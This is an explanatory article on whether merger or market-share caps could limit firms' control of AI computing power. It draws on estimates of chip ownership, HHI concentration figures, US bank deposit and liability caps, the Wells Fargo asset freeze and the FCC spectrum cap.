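# Merger and market-share caps as limits on control of AI computing power and frontier models

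## What a concentration limit is, and how shares of AI compute are measured

A concentration limit is a rule that restricts how large a share of a market or scarce resource a single firm may hold. Governments have set such limits on bank deposits, radio spectrum, cable television and broadcasting, mostly because lawmakers feared that a few firms would otherwise gain too much power over prices, credit or public debate. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises a similar fear, because training and running the most capable models takes vast computing power, known as compute, and a handful of companies own most of the specialised chips that supply it. Whether a market-share limit could restrain those companies' control of compute depends on what the rule counts, what triggers it, who enforces it, and whether it covers firms that grow by building their own data centres.

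AI products come out of a supply chain with four main stages. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the processors. Google and Amazon also design chips, chiefly for their own data centres, and Huawei does so for customers in China. Manufacturers then make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Cloud companies buy the chips, install them in data centres and rent out much of the capacity. The largest data-centre owners, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Finally, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use the capacity to train and run frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. A firm can work at several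 stages, as Google does by designing chips, running a cloud and developing frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent what they use.

### Four kinds of limit

Laws limit concentration in roughly four ways.

- A merger-only cap applies when a firm buys another firm, and at no other time. A US bank, for instance, generally may not buy a bank in another state if the combined company would hold more than 10% of the country's deposits.
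- A holdings cap covers everything a firm has, whether it bought it or built it. In 2004 Congress set 39% of US television households as the most that one broadcaster's stations may reach.
- A presumption treats a share above some level as unlawful unless the firm can show otherwise. US agencies presume that a merger does harm if it leaves one firm with more than 30% of a market and raises concentration by more than a set amount.
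- A threshold that triggers duties leaves the firm's size alone and adds obligations. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, may have to follow special rules on how it treats rivals and customers.

These differences can matter more than the percentages. A cap or presumption that applies only to mergers does not limit a firm that grows without buying competitors. A holdings cap does, but this means penalising a firm that simply outgrew its rivals. Duties can apply to a large firm however it grew, but they do not make it smaller.

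### Numerator, denominator and trigger

A percentage limit needs a numerator, a denominator and a trigger. The numerator is the amount counted as the firm's own, and the denominator is the size of the whole market. The trigger is the event or level that makes the rule apply, such as an application to merge or a holding that exceeds the stated share. All three are fairly easy to establish for US bank deposits, because banks report their deposits to regulators in dollars, the regulators add them up, and a bank must ask permission before buying another.

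Shares of AI compute are harder to measure. No public register lists the world's AI chips and their owners. Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them means little, so somebody has to choose a unit. Several firms may also have a claim on the same chip: the cloud company that owns it, the AI developer that rents it, and sometimes an outside investor who paid for part of the data centre. A percentage limit is also awkward because a firm can cross it without buying anything, if a rival retires old hardware or a statistician revises the world total.

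### Who owns the world's AI chips

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), which express any AI chip as a number of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the same figure for the H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU (the company's in-house AI chip) performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

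Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google held about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI calculated that the five hyperscalers together held 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The other four were Microsoft with just under 3.5 million H100e, Amazon with 2.5 million, Meta with 2.25 million and Oracle with just over 1 million, according to Epoch AI figures reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). All Chinese customers combined owned a little over 5% of the total.

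Companies rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates their holdings from sales revenue. It divides the revenue that chip sellers report by estimated average prices to get the number of chips sold, then allocates those chips among owners. Nvidia has told investors that large cloud providers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have split that half by company. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data-centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue at the time, so 19% of the total is equivalent to roughly 21% of data-centre sales.

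Epoch AI corrects the implied purchases by comparing them with each company's reported capital spending, which led it to raise Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre sales from about 11% to about 13%. It also adjusts for the discounts that big buyers get. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. With *h* at about one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3 to 6%.

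Chips that companies design for themselves are easier to assign to an owner. Epoch AI assigns every TPU sold through 2025 to Google, every Amazon Trainium chip to Amazon, and every Huawei chip to Chinese customers as a group.

These estimates have wide margins of error. Epoch AI runs its calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, then reports the median and the range that holds 90% of the results. For Google's TPUs, the median is almost 4 million H100e and the range is 3.1 million to 4.5 million. If everything else in the estimate stays fixed, that range alone would put Google's share of world compute between about 22% and 27%, so Google could be either above or below a 25% cap.

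The ranges do not account for some other gaps. The China total leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e for 2024 and 2025. By comparison, its median estimate of the Nvidia compute that China has acquired through official channels since 2022 is only 400,000 H100e. The ownership figures also omit the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though according to Epoch AI both make far fewer than Google or Amazon. Epoch AI also assigns ownership informally. For example, it credits all of Colossus 2, a large data centre in Memphis, to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, although outside investors own part of it. A regulator with the power to demand purchase records could produce much better estimates, but it would still have to write a legal definition of ownership that covers joint ventures and leased buildings.

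The right unit for measuring AI compute is open to dispute. Peak operations per second are a reasonable guide to a chip's value for training a model, but a poorer guide to its value for inference, the work of running a trained model for users, which depends heavily on memory. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) applies an Epoch AI index that estimates how many long, multi-step AI tasks a chip can serve at once. The world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, but only 2.6-fold in 8-bit operations. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language account of the work, reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips accounted for about 73% of inference capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of peak compute. A cap written in one unit would therefore restrict different firms from a cap written in the other. The inference index is also imperfect.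 When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, one Blackwell system delivered about half the predicted throughput.

Measured shares also depend on the date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before. That is about half of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025. A regulator using annual figures would be describing a market that had already changed.

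### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists usually sum up a whole market's concentration in one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The recipe is to take each firm's percentage share, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

A market with one firm scores 100² = 10,000, while a market with ten equal firms scores 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when one firm pulls ahead even if the number of firms stays the same. A merger between firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*.

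With a world total of 20 million H100e, the end-2025 estimates give this:

| Owner | H100e held (approx.) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 million | 5% | 25 |
| The five together | 14.25 million | 71% | about 1,240 |

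Many smaller owners hold the other 29% of the world's compute. The largest of them is probably CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, with about 850,000 H100e, or 4.3%. If none of the others is larger, the squares of their shares add up to at most 4.3 × 29, or about 125. The index for ownership of compute is therefore between roughly 1,240 and 1,365.

An index of 1,240 is modest. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, and eight firms of equal size would score about 1,240. A merger of Microsoft and Oracle would add only 2 × 17.5 × 5 = 175 points.

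The HHI is a tool for judging competition, and economists disagree about its value even for that. Carl Shapiro has argued that higher concentration may only mean that efficient firms won customers. A government worried about control needs to know instead what a single owner could do with its chips. Epoch AI estimates that 1 million H100e would let a lab do dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Each of the five hyperscalers owned at least that much at the end of 2025, in a market that the index would rate as fairly open.

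### Owning compute and using it

Ownership figures almost entirely leave out the best-known AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own next to none of the chips they use and rent them from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had available for research, training and inference in December 2025. The median estimate was 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI (90% range 1.25 to 2.19 million) and 1.19 million for Anthropic (0.84 to 1.72 million). OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 3.5 million, which is consistent with the earlier, rougher figure of under 4 million in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

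Set beside the ownership figures, the same companies change size:

| Company | Owns (H100e) | Share of chips sold | Its AI lab uses (H100e) | Share of chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% | 1.58 million | 8% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | no estimate | – |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% | 1.0 million | 5% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% | 0.62 million | 3% |
| OpenAI | almost none | about 0% | 1.74 million | 9% |
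| Anthropic | almost none | about 0% | 1.19 million | 6% |

Google has the largest share in the table if the law counts ownership. If it counts use by frontier labs, OpenAI probably comes first, with Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, close behind. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and some of the remainder runs services such as recommendations. The DeepMind estimate of 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e is among the least certain in the table because outsiders have to guess how Google divides its chips, as they do for Meta.

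A developer's measured share of compute also depends on how "use" is defined. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips and sells its own customers access to them. Before 2026 OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from those products and did not pay for the computing, so Epoch AI leaves that capacity out of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts the effect of such choices at 10 to 25% of a developer's estimate. Either company could reasonably argue that the chips should count toward the other's total.

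A developer's share also depends on the total used as the denominator. Sellers had delivered about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI's 1.74 million is 9% of the 20 million, 11% of the 16 million and nearly 15% of the 12 million. The five developers together used about 6.1 million, or 31% of the chips delivered and about half of the lowest estimate of chips running.

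Contracts signed in 2026 show why it matters whether a cap counts owned or rented compute. xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic, which would not change either company's share under a cap on owned compute. Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion of TPUs directly from Broadcom, enough by Epoch AI's estimate to give it 600,000 chips in 2026, or about 1.4 million H100e. If Anthropic becomes their legal owner, a cap on owned compute would count them all, although the company might have rented the same chips from Google and used them in the same way. Counting both owned and rented compute would close the loophole, but the shares would then add up to more than 100%, because a rented chip would count for both its owner and its tenant.

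The leaders are also gaining share fastest when share is measured by compute used. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Anthropic's was probably growing faster still. Epoch AI made a deliberately simple projection in which the two companies start with 20% of the world's running compute and their compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI doubts that the chip industry could sustain this, but a cap on used compute that would not restrict the leaders at today's shares could do so within a few years.

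### Concentration at each layer of the supply chain

A limit might apply to more than compute ownership. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the HHI for each layer of the supply chain and found that it rises steeply from the finished model back towards the factories.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by usage | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
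| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Most advanced lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| AI accelerators (the processors themselves) | 86% (one firm) | not calculated |

Akimitsu squares only the market shares of firms that a source names and treats the rest as tiny, so the HHI scores are minimums. The accelerator row has no HHI because analysts report only the leader's share, but that share of 86% implies an HHI of at least about 7,400 (86²).

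The 86% figure is somewhat suspect because Google's TPUs mostly never reach the open market, so a count of chips sold to outsiders will tend to miss them. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* includes in-house chips and measures in H100e. It puts Nvidia's share of the compute shipped in the last quarter of 2025 at about 65.5%, with Google second at 976,000 H100e, or nearly 22%. Squaring those shares and the smaller ones for AMD, Amazon and Huawei gives an HHI of about 4,800. By either method, chip design is far more concentrated than cloud or models, and Nvidia would immediately exceed a 30% limit. But counting chips made instead of chips sold lowers Nvidia's share by about 20 percentage points, and someone drafting a limit could choose between the two without noticing.

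High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174 because three suppliers make the world's entire output. Two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Akimitsu argues from cases like this that antitrust law cannot reach the most concentrated layers because foreign companies or states control them, so governments must rely on export controls and industrial policy there. This argument holds fairly well for ASML and TSMC but fails for accelerators, because Nvidia is an American company that US authorities can regulate.

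At the model layer, the HHI of 1,150 is based only on traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models from different suppliers. On 20 July 2026 the largest provider there had 19% of usage and no other reached 16%. But OpenRouter's customers are unusually likely to shop around, and its data exclude the very large number of people who use ChatGPT directly. Chinese models with freely downloadable weights drew about 66% of its activity, which is hard to reconcile with the revenues of the big American labs. A count of frontier models released in 2025 gives an even lower HHI of around 490, but it counts a minor release the same as a market leader.

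By contrast, when Akimitsu grouped the frontier models released in 2026 up to July by their developers' nationality, the HHI was about 5,500, because organisations in the United States and China produced nearly all of them.

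## The 10% caps on US banks

Congress has twice barred US banks from exceeding a 10% share by buying other companies. The Riegle-Neal Interstate Banking and Branching Efficiency Act of 1994 measures that share by deposits, while Section 622 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled financial regulation after the banking crisis, measures it by liabilities. Because banks report the figures in their own filings, the effect of these merger-only caps on the market's largest firms is fairly clear.

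### The deposit cap of 1994

Riegle-Neal lifted federal restrictions on buying banks across state lines, and the deposit cap came with it. As the Federal Reserve's *Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2014) explains, regulators generally may not approve the purchase of a bank based in another state if the buyer has more than 10% of all US deposits, or would have after the deal. (The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the US central bank and also supervises the largest banking groups.)

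A bank above the 10% cap can still buy a bank based in its own state. Until 2010 it could also buy thrifts, savings institutions that mostly make home loans. But the Act has no exception for small deals, so a bank above the cap generally cannot buy even a tiny healthy bank in another state.

Counting only deposits also lets a bank make room for a purchase by replacing deposits with the same amount borrowed from investors, who may withdraw it faster in a panic. The bank's share of deposits falls while its total assets stay the same. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of US financial regulators, made this criticism in its *Study & Recommendations Regarding Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2011). Congress had told the Council to study the second cap before the Fed wrote the detailed rules.

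### The liabilities cap of 2010

Section 622 bars a financial company from merging with or taking control of another company if the combined firm would have more than 10% of the liabilities of all financial companies. The target can be any kind of company, in any country. "Financial company" covers banks, their parent companies, foreign banks with US branches, and retailers that own an insured bank. The term excludes insurers and securities firms that have no bank, unless regulators have designated them for supervision, and the liabilities of excluded firms do not count toward the industry total.

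For most banks, "liabilities" does not mean what it means in ordinary accounting. The Fed starts with risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan in full and a safe asset at a fraction of its value or at nothing. It then subtracts the bank's capital, the cushion of shareholders' money and similar funds that absorbs losses:

Liabilities = *R* + *D*(1/*r* − 1) − *C*

Here *R* is risk-weighted assets, *C* is regulatory capital, *D* is the value of assets, such as goodwill, that the capital rules have already deducted from capital, and *r* is the bank's ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets. The middle term adds the deducted assets back. Its multiplier is 1/0.08 − 1 = 11.5 at a capital ratio of 8% and 5.25 at 16%, so the same deducted assets add less to the total for a well-capitalised bank.

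A bank with $1,000 billion of business loans weighted at 100%, capital of $100 billion and no deducted assets has liabilities of $900 billion under section 622. If it swaps half the loans for government bonds with a weight of zero, the figure falls to $400 billion, although the bank is as large as before. The Council considered this an advantage, because a bank that wanted to make acquisitions would have a reason to shed risk or raise capital. The formula also counts commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet, but it measures something quite different from size. At the end of 2009, US bank holding companies had liabilities of $13.3 trillion under ordinary accounting and $8.3 trillion under the section 622 formula.

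When applying the cap, the Fed counts the worldwide liabilities of a US company but only the US liabilities of a foreign one. The cap could therefore stop a large American bank from buying a foreign rival but allow the rival to buy the American bank. The Council worried that this could leave more of the largest firms in the US market under foreign ownership, and it asked the Fed to monitor the issue.

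The Fed publishes the denominator by 1 July each year. It averages the sector's total liabilities at the end of the two previous calendar years. The Council recommended the average because year-end figures take months to collect and check, and because a single year's total could jump if, say, regulators brought one huge insurer into the count. The Federal Reserve's *Announcement of Financial Sector Liabilities* (2024) puts the total at $23.92 trillion at the end of 2022 and $23.36 trillion at the end of 2023, for an average of $23.64 trillion. A 10% limit based on single-year totals would have fallen by about $56 billion.

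Aggregate financial sector liabilities for July 2026 to June 2027 are $23,847,731,488,000, according to Govly's *Federal Reserve System Notice* (2026), a summary of the Fed's announcement. The limit is 10% of that, or about $2.385 trillion. PolicyRisk's *New Cap Bars Banks From Topping $2.38 Trillion* (2026) says companies above this level "can't merge or grow", but the claim about growth is wrong because Section 622 restricts only acquisitions.

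Collecting the data takes little work. Most companies already file the necessary figures with a regulator. The rest report a single number to the Fed on a form that the Fed expected to take five hours in the first year and two hours a year after that.

The rule also needs a definition of control, because a bank can gain power over another company without buying all of it. Under US banking law, a company controls another if it can vote 25% or more of any class of the other's voting shares, can choose a majority of its directors, or otherwise has a controlling influence over its management or policies. A bank above the section 622 limit can still buy a stake that doesn't give it control. The Fed had also planned to exempt merchant banking, in which banks buy into non-financial companies as investments. One commenter objected that this would let banks take effective control of companies despite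 the limit, and the Fed dropped the exemption for stakes that give control.

Three kinds of acquisition can go ahead above the limit if the Fed consents in writing:

- the purchase of a failing bank or other insured deposit-taker;
- a purchase that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and sells off failed banks, assists;
- small deals that together add no more than $2 billion to the buyer's liabilities in twelve months.

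The Fed checks whether a small deal could threaten financial stability, and normally decides within 90 days. If the assets added by the year's deals total less than $100 million, the buyer only has to notify the Fed within ten days of closing. One commenter wanted the $2 billion allowance raised to $5 billion, but the Fed kept it because it already presumed purchases below that size posed little risk.

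Enforcement relies heavily on banks to monitor themselves. The Fed proposed requiring a company to give notice before closing a sizeable deal that would leave it with more than 8% of the sector's liabilities, but dropped this after commenters argued that companies could do their own monitoring. If a bank breaks the limit, the Fed can make it sell what it bought. Many deals also need the Fed's approval under other laws, and the Fed checks the limit then. Those laws let it refuse a merger that threatens financial stability even if the merged bank would be well below 10%.

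### What happened to the largest banks

The deposit cap did not restrict any bank at first. Regulators did not calculate banks' shares under the Act until 2003, because no bank was near 10%. The Council's figures for 2003 to 2009 show how quickly that changed. The last column below comes from the FDIC's annual survey of branches, as Dela Cruz and Gull (2024) reported it for S&P Global, and is not strictly comparable with the Council's figures.

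| Share of US deposits (%) | 2003 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 7.4 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Wells Fargo | 4.6 | 4.2 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 3.8 | 7.4 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| Citigroup | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| The four together | 19.3 | 25.8 | 34.9 | 34.7 | 34.9 |

The big jumps in share came from acquisitions. Wells Fargo more than doubled its share in 2008, the year it bought Wachovia. JPMorgan gained 2.5 percentage points that year, when it took over the failed thrift Washington Mutual. According to the Council, acquisitions brought three banks up to the cap, and Bank of America then passed it by buying institutions that the cap did not cover. Congress closed the main gap in 2010 by extending the cap to thrifts.

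The four banks' combined share rose by about 15 points in the six years to 2009, then hardly changed over the next fifteen years. The caps probably explain some of that stability, but not all of it. The financial crisis put several very large institutions up for sale at once, which did not happen again on that scale, and a separate restriction kept Wells Fargo from growing for much of the later period.

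In 2011, the Council noted that neither cap stops a bank from growing internally, but that large banks had generally failed to gain much deposit share that way. If that pattern continued, it wrote, the caps should keep banks from rising far above 10%.

Evidence from smaller banks mostly supports the Council. Tariq and Mantone (2026) followed six banks that had made large acquisitions since 2018 and compared each bank's later share of national deposits with the combined share at the time of the deal. Truist, formed by a 2019 merger, fell from 2.70% to a low of 2.28% in 2024 and closed about 40% of its branches. First Horizon's share fell every year, from 0.446% to 0.367%. PNC's share was still below its starting point even after it bought another bank. Tariq and Mantone concluded that banks struggled to gain share without another deal, but Huntington is an exception in their data. Its share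 rose from 0.885% at the time of its merger to 0.915% by June 2024, and it did not announce its next acquisitions until 2025.

### JPMorgan and First Republic

JPMorgan fits the Council's forecast least well. In the first quarter of 2023 it held $1.95 trillion of US deposits, or 11.2% of the national total, according to *JP Morgan heading for highest ever share of US deposits* (Risk Quantum, 2023). By an FDIC measure, its share was 11.81%. *Lawmakers ask how big is too big for US banks* (Kirkel, 2023) reported that JPMorgan had passed 10% through organic growth.

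How much JPMorgan gained in this way depends on the starting year. Its share has risen by 2.7 points from 8.5% at the end of 2009. But that was an unusually low year, and the gain since 2008 is only 1.2 points. Part of the gain came quickly during the pandemic, when households and companies had far more cash than usual. Irum and Gull (2021) reported that JPMorgan's deposits grew by 17.9% in the year to June 2021 and its share rose by 0.73 points, while Bank of America's deposits grew by 8.4% and its share fell.

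JPMorgan Chase has also opened more than 1,000 branches since 2018, many in regions where it had little presence before, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. William Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, has said that a bank with 7% or 8% of the branches in a market collects a disproportionate amount of deposits per branch. If he is right, a large bank's organic growth may get easier as it expands, a possibility the Council did not consider.

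On 1 May 2023 JPMorgan bought First Republic, a California bank that had just failed. JPMorgan was already above the 10% deposit cap, which would normally have blocked the purchase, but Riegle-Neal exempts purchases of a bank that is "in default or in danger of default" or that receives help from the FDIC. Antitrust law has a similar defence for mergers with failing firms. The FDIC must accept the bid that costs its insurance fund the least. Todd Phillips, a fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, told Kirkel that, as he understood it, the second-best bid was not much worse, but that the FDIC could not consider that the winner was already the country's largest bank.

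The exception for failed banks therefore applies when the pressure to exceed a cap is greatest. Large banks are the most likely to win the bidding for failed banks in a crisis because they can raise money more cheaply, as JD Vance, then a senator, argued. Vance proposed to let a bank above the cap buy a failed one only if nobody else had bid, and the Senate banking committee approved the amendment in June 2023 with votes from both parties. Thomas Hoenig, a former vice-chair of the FDIC, worried that the industry would become more concentrated if a series of regional banks failed and only the giants bought them. The 20 largest banks already held about 70% of deposits.

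JPMorgan's share has slipped since the purchase, from about 12% in June 2023 to 11.54% a year later. The bank reports 11.1% for 2025, up two points from 2019 and down 0.2 points from 2024, but this figure counts only retail deposits, so it is not the share that the cap measures. The evidence so far supports the Council's view that the largest banks would not grow far beyond 10%, but contradicts its assumption that none of them could reach 10% without buying a competitor.

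JPMorgan wants to grow further, and neither 10% cap prevents it from doing so without acquisitions. Fintool, citing a Financial Times interview with the head of JPMorgan's consumer bank, reports that the bank is targeting 15% of US retail deposits and plans to open more than 160 branches in 2026. In February 2026 an analyst asked its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, whether the bank would spend its spare capital on an acquisition. Dimon answered that "we can grow organically in every business we're in" and predicted that the bank could use $40 billion to $50 billion this way over five years, according to the transcript in JPMorgan Chase's *2026 Company Update* (2026).

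### Should organic growth be exempt?

The official case for exempting organic growth is that it is slower than growth by acquisition, which gives managers, investors and regulators time to adjust. An acquisition can make a bank much larger overnight, and the Council argued that very large acquisitions produce firms that are harder to run, understand and supervise. The Council also thought that, with the exemption, the cap would do little harm to efficiency or the supply of credit, because a bank at the limit could still win customers at home and open subsidiaries abroad.

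A cap that also covered deposits gained without mergers would be much harsher. In early 2023 JPMorgan would have had to shed about $205 billion of deposits to get down to 10%, either by turning customers away or by offering them worse terms until they left. The Council saw a mild version of this problem even in a merger-only cap, since a bank that hoped to make an acquisition might compete less hard for some business to stay below the cap.

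Capping only mergers is also more practical than capping internal growth. A buyer chooses to merge and can wait until a regulator has calculated the combined share. But a bank's share can rise above a cap without the bank choosing it, as JPMorgan's pandemic deposits suggest, and someone would then have to decide how quickly the bank must shrink and which customers should go.

However, section 622 is meant to reduce the danger that comes from a bank's size, and the failure of a bank with 12% of the country's deposits would do the same damage whether it had grown by mergers or by opening its own branches. Phillips told Kirkel that the cap is "already very, very high" and that it is hard to see what a bank with 15% of deposits could do that one with 10% could not. The Council accepted that firms well below 10% could threaten the financial system if they failed, and relied on other rules, such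 as tougher supervision of large banks, to address that risk.

Critics also attack the caps from the opposite side. Katie Cox, who oversaw bank mergers at the Fed for more than 20 years, told Kirkel that Congress had no empirical basis for 10%. She said no bank was near 5% in 1994, so the figure looked generous. Cox also pointed out that the denominator omits Americans' deposits at online banks based abroad. Keith Noreika, a former acting head of the agency that charters national banks, thinks the count should reflect competition from technology companies and private lenders, which do not take deposits in the ordinary way. Both objections to the denominator would apply more strongly to a holdings cap, where a mistake could force a bank to shrink as well as stop it from buying others.

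*JPMorgan and BofA Need to Make Room at Top Table* (Davies, 2026) argues that the remedy is more mergers, at least among the banks below the top. Three banks hold more than 30% of household deposits, and Davies considers fears about creating more giants largely overblown. The caps leave plenty of room for such mergers. Fifth Third, which agreed in 2025 to buy Comerica, would still have only 1.27% of deposits after the purchase.

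The case for the exemption depends on how fast firms can grow without mergers. JPMorgan needed more than a decade to gain a few points of share, and its share has since slipped. The five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose by eight points in two years, mostly because they bought chips and built data centres, so a copy of the bank caps would not have slowed them.

### The freeze on Wells Fargo

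The Fed has limited one large bank's organic growth, though as a penalty. Wells Fargo's employees had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, and in February 2018 the Fed ordered the bank to stop growing until it had improved its governance and risk controls. The bank's average assets over any two consecutive quarters could not exceed its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion.

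This rule was simpler than a share cap because the Fed needed no national total and a rival's decline could not push Wells Fargo over the limit. The bank already reported its assets every quarter to a supervisor that knew its finances and could refuse it permission for other things it wanted to do. AI companies have no such supervisor, although proposals for bank-style AI charters would create one.

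The Fed's limit on Wells Fargo's assets held until the Fed lifted it in June 2025. Wells Fargo then added more assets than any of the other three largest banks in each of the next two quarters, $81.71 billion in the third (S&P Global, 2025) and $85.70 billion in the fourth (S&P Global, 2026), and ended the year with about $2.15 trillion. Subtracting the two increases gives roughly $1.98 trillion for the middle of 2025, almost the same as at the end of 2017. JPMorgan's assets grew from about $2.5 trillion at the end of 2017 to more than $4.4 trillion at the end of 2025.

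Wells Fargo's burst of growth after the freeze suggests that the freeze had held it back, though nobody can say how much of JPMorgan's growth it would have matched without the freeze. Inflation made the limit tighter every year. US consumer prices rose by about 30% over the period, so a bank with the same assets in dollars was more than a fifth smaller in real terms. The freeze also hurt the public, because a bank at its limit has to drop one loan to make another. In April 2020 the Fed loosened the order so that Wells Fargo could make emergency pandemic loans to small businesses without counting them toward the limit.

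The bank could still choose what to give up. Its deposits grew by 2.9% in the year to June 2024, as fast as those of any of the 15 largest banks, because the order limited its total assets but not how it funded them. A cloud company under a freeze on its chips would presumably make similar choices, keeping its most valuable work and turning other customers away.

The order had no expiry date, and the Fed had to judge whether the bank's management had improved. The Fed took more than seven years to lift the ceiling, and it ended the rest of the order only in March 2026, according to a headline on Regulatory Report's *aggregate financial sector liabilities* page.

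A freeze of that length would be far more severe in AI. If a company with a quarter of the world's compute had been unable to add any chips in 2025, when the world total roughly tripled, its share would have fallen to about 8% by the end of the year.

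## US caps on radio spectrum, cable subscribers and television audiences

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the US airwaves and regulates broadcasting and cable television, has set limits that reach further than the bank caps. It has limited how much radio spectrum a mobile carrier may hold, how many of the country's pay-television subscribers one cable company may serve, and how many households one owner's television stations may reach. The FCC ended the spectrum cap in 2003, and a court struck down the cable cap in 2009. In August 2026 the FCC voted to repeal the television cap, and opponents are asking two appeals courts to overturn the repeal.

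### The spectrum cap

A mobile network can carry more calls and data if it has more radio spectrum, which the FCC licenses area by area in megahertz (MHz). In 1994 the FCC barred any carrier from holding more than 45 MHz of mobile spectrum in one area. The FCC's *1998 Biennial Regulatory Review Spectrum Aggregation Limits for Wireless Telecommunications Carriers* (1999) explains that the cap covered cellular service, a newer service called PCS, and a radio service first used to dispatch vehicles. These bands came to about 180 MHz, so the cap was about a quarter of the total, and at least four carriers had to share an area if all its spectrum was in use.

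The cap covered every licence a carrier held, whether bought from a rival or won at auction. A carrier could not make more spectrum, so these were the only ways to grow its holdings. But it could sign up as many customers as it liked if it built more towers or installed better equipment.

The spectrum cap is the closest precedent for a limit on compute because it restricted an input that firms need to compete, rather than their sales. The FCC feared that a carrier with enough spectrum could shut out efficient rivals and raise prices, or withhold capacity from the market. A company that bought far more AI chips than it needed could do the same to other AI developers.

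Spectrum is much easier to cap than compute, however. The government issues every licence and so knows who holds what. The supply also grows slowly, so 45 MHz remained a meaningful limit for several years. The world's total compute, measured in H100e, roughly tripled during 2025, so a fixed cap on each company set at the start of that year would have been about a third as large a share of the total by the end.

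The FCC counted a carrier's spectrum as also belonging to any company that owned 20% or more of the carrier, including nonvoting shares, whereas the main bank test starts at 25% of voting shares. The threshold was 40% for small businesses and rural telephone companies, and in 1999 the FCC extended it to passive institutional investors. The FCC also counted a carrier's spectrum as belonging to an outside manager who significantly influenced its prices or services, and to another carrier that marketed services jointly with it in a way that affected prices. Loans did not count, and options to buy shares counted only once exercised. A compute cap with similar rules would count an AI developer's computing power as belonging to a cloud company that owned 20% of the developer, but not to one that had only lent it money.

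In 1995 a federal appeals court sent back a separate FCC rule on how much PCS spectrum cellular companies could own. According to the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review*, the agency responded by dropping its limits on individual services and relying on the 45 MHz cap alone. This time it supported the number with calculations using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, which it said showed that mobile markets could become highly concentrated without the cap.

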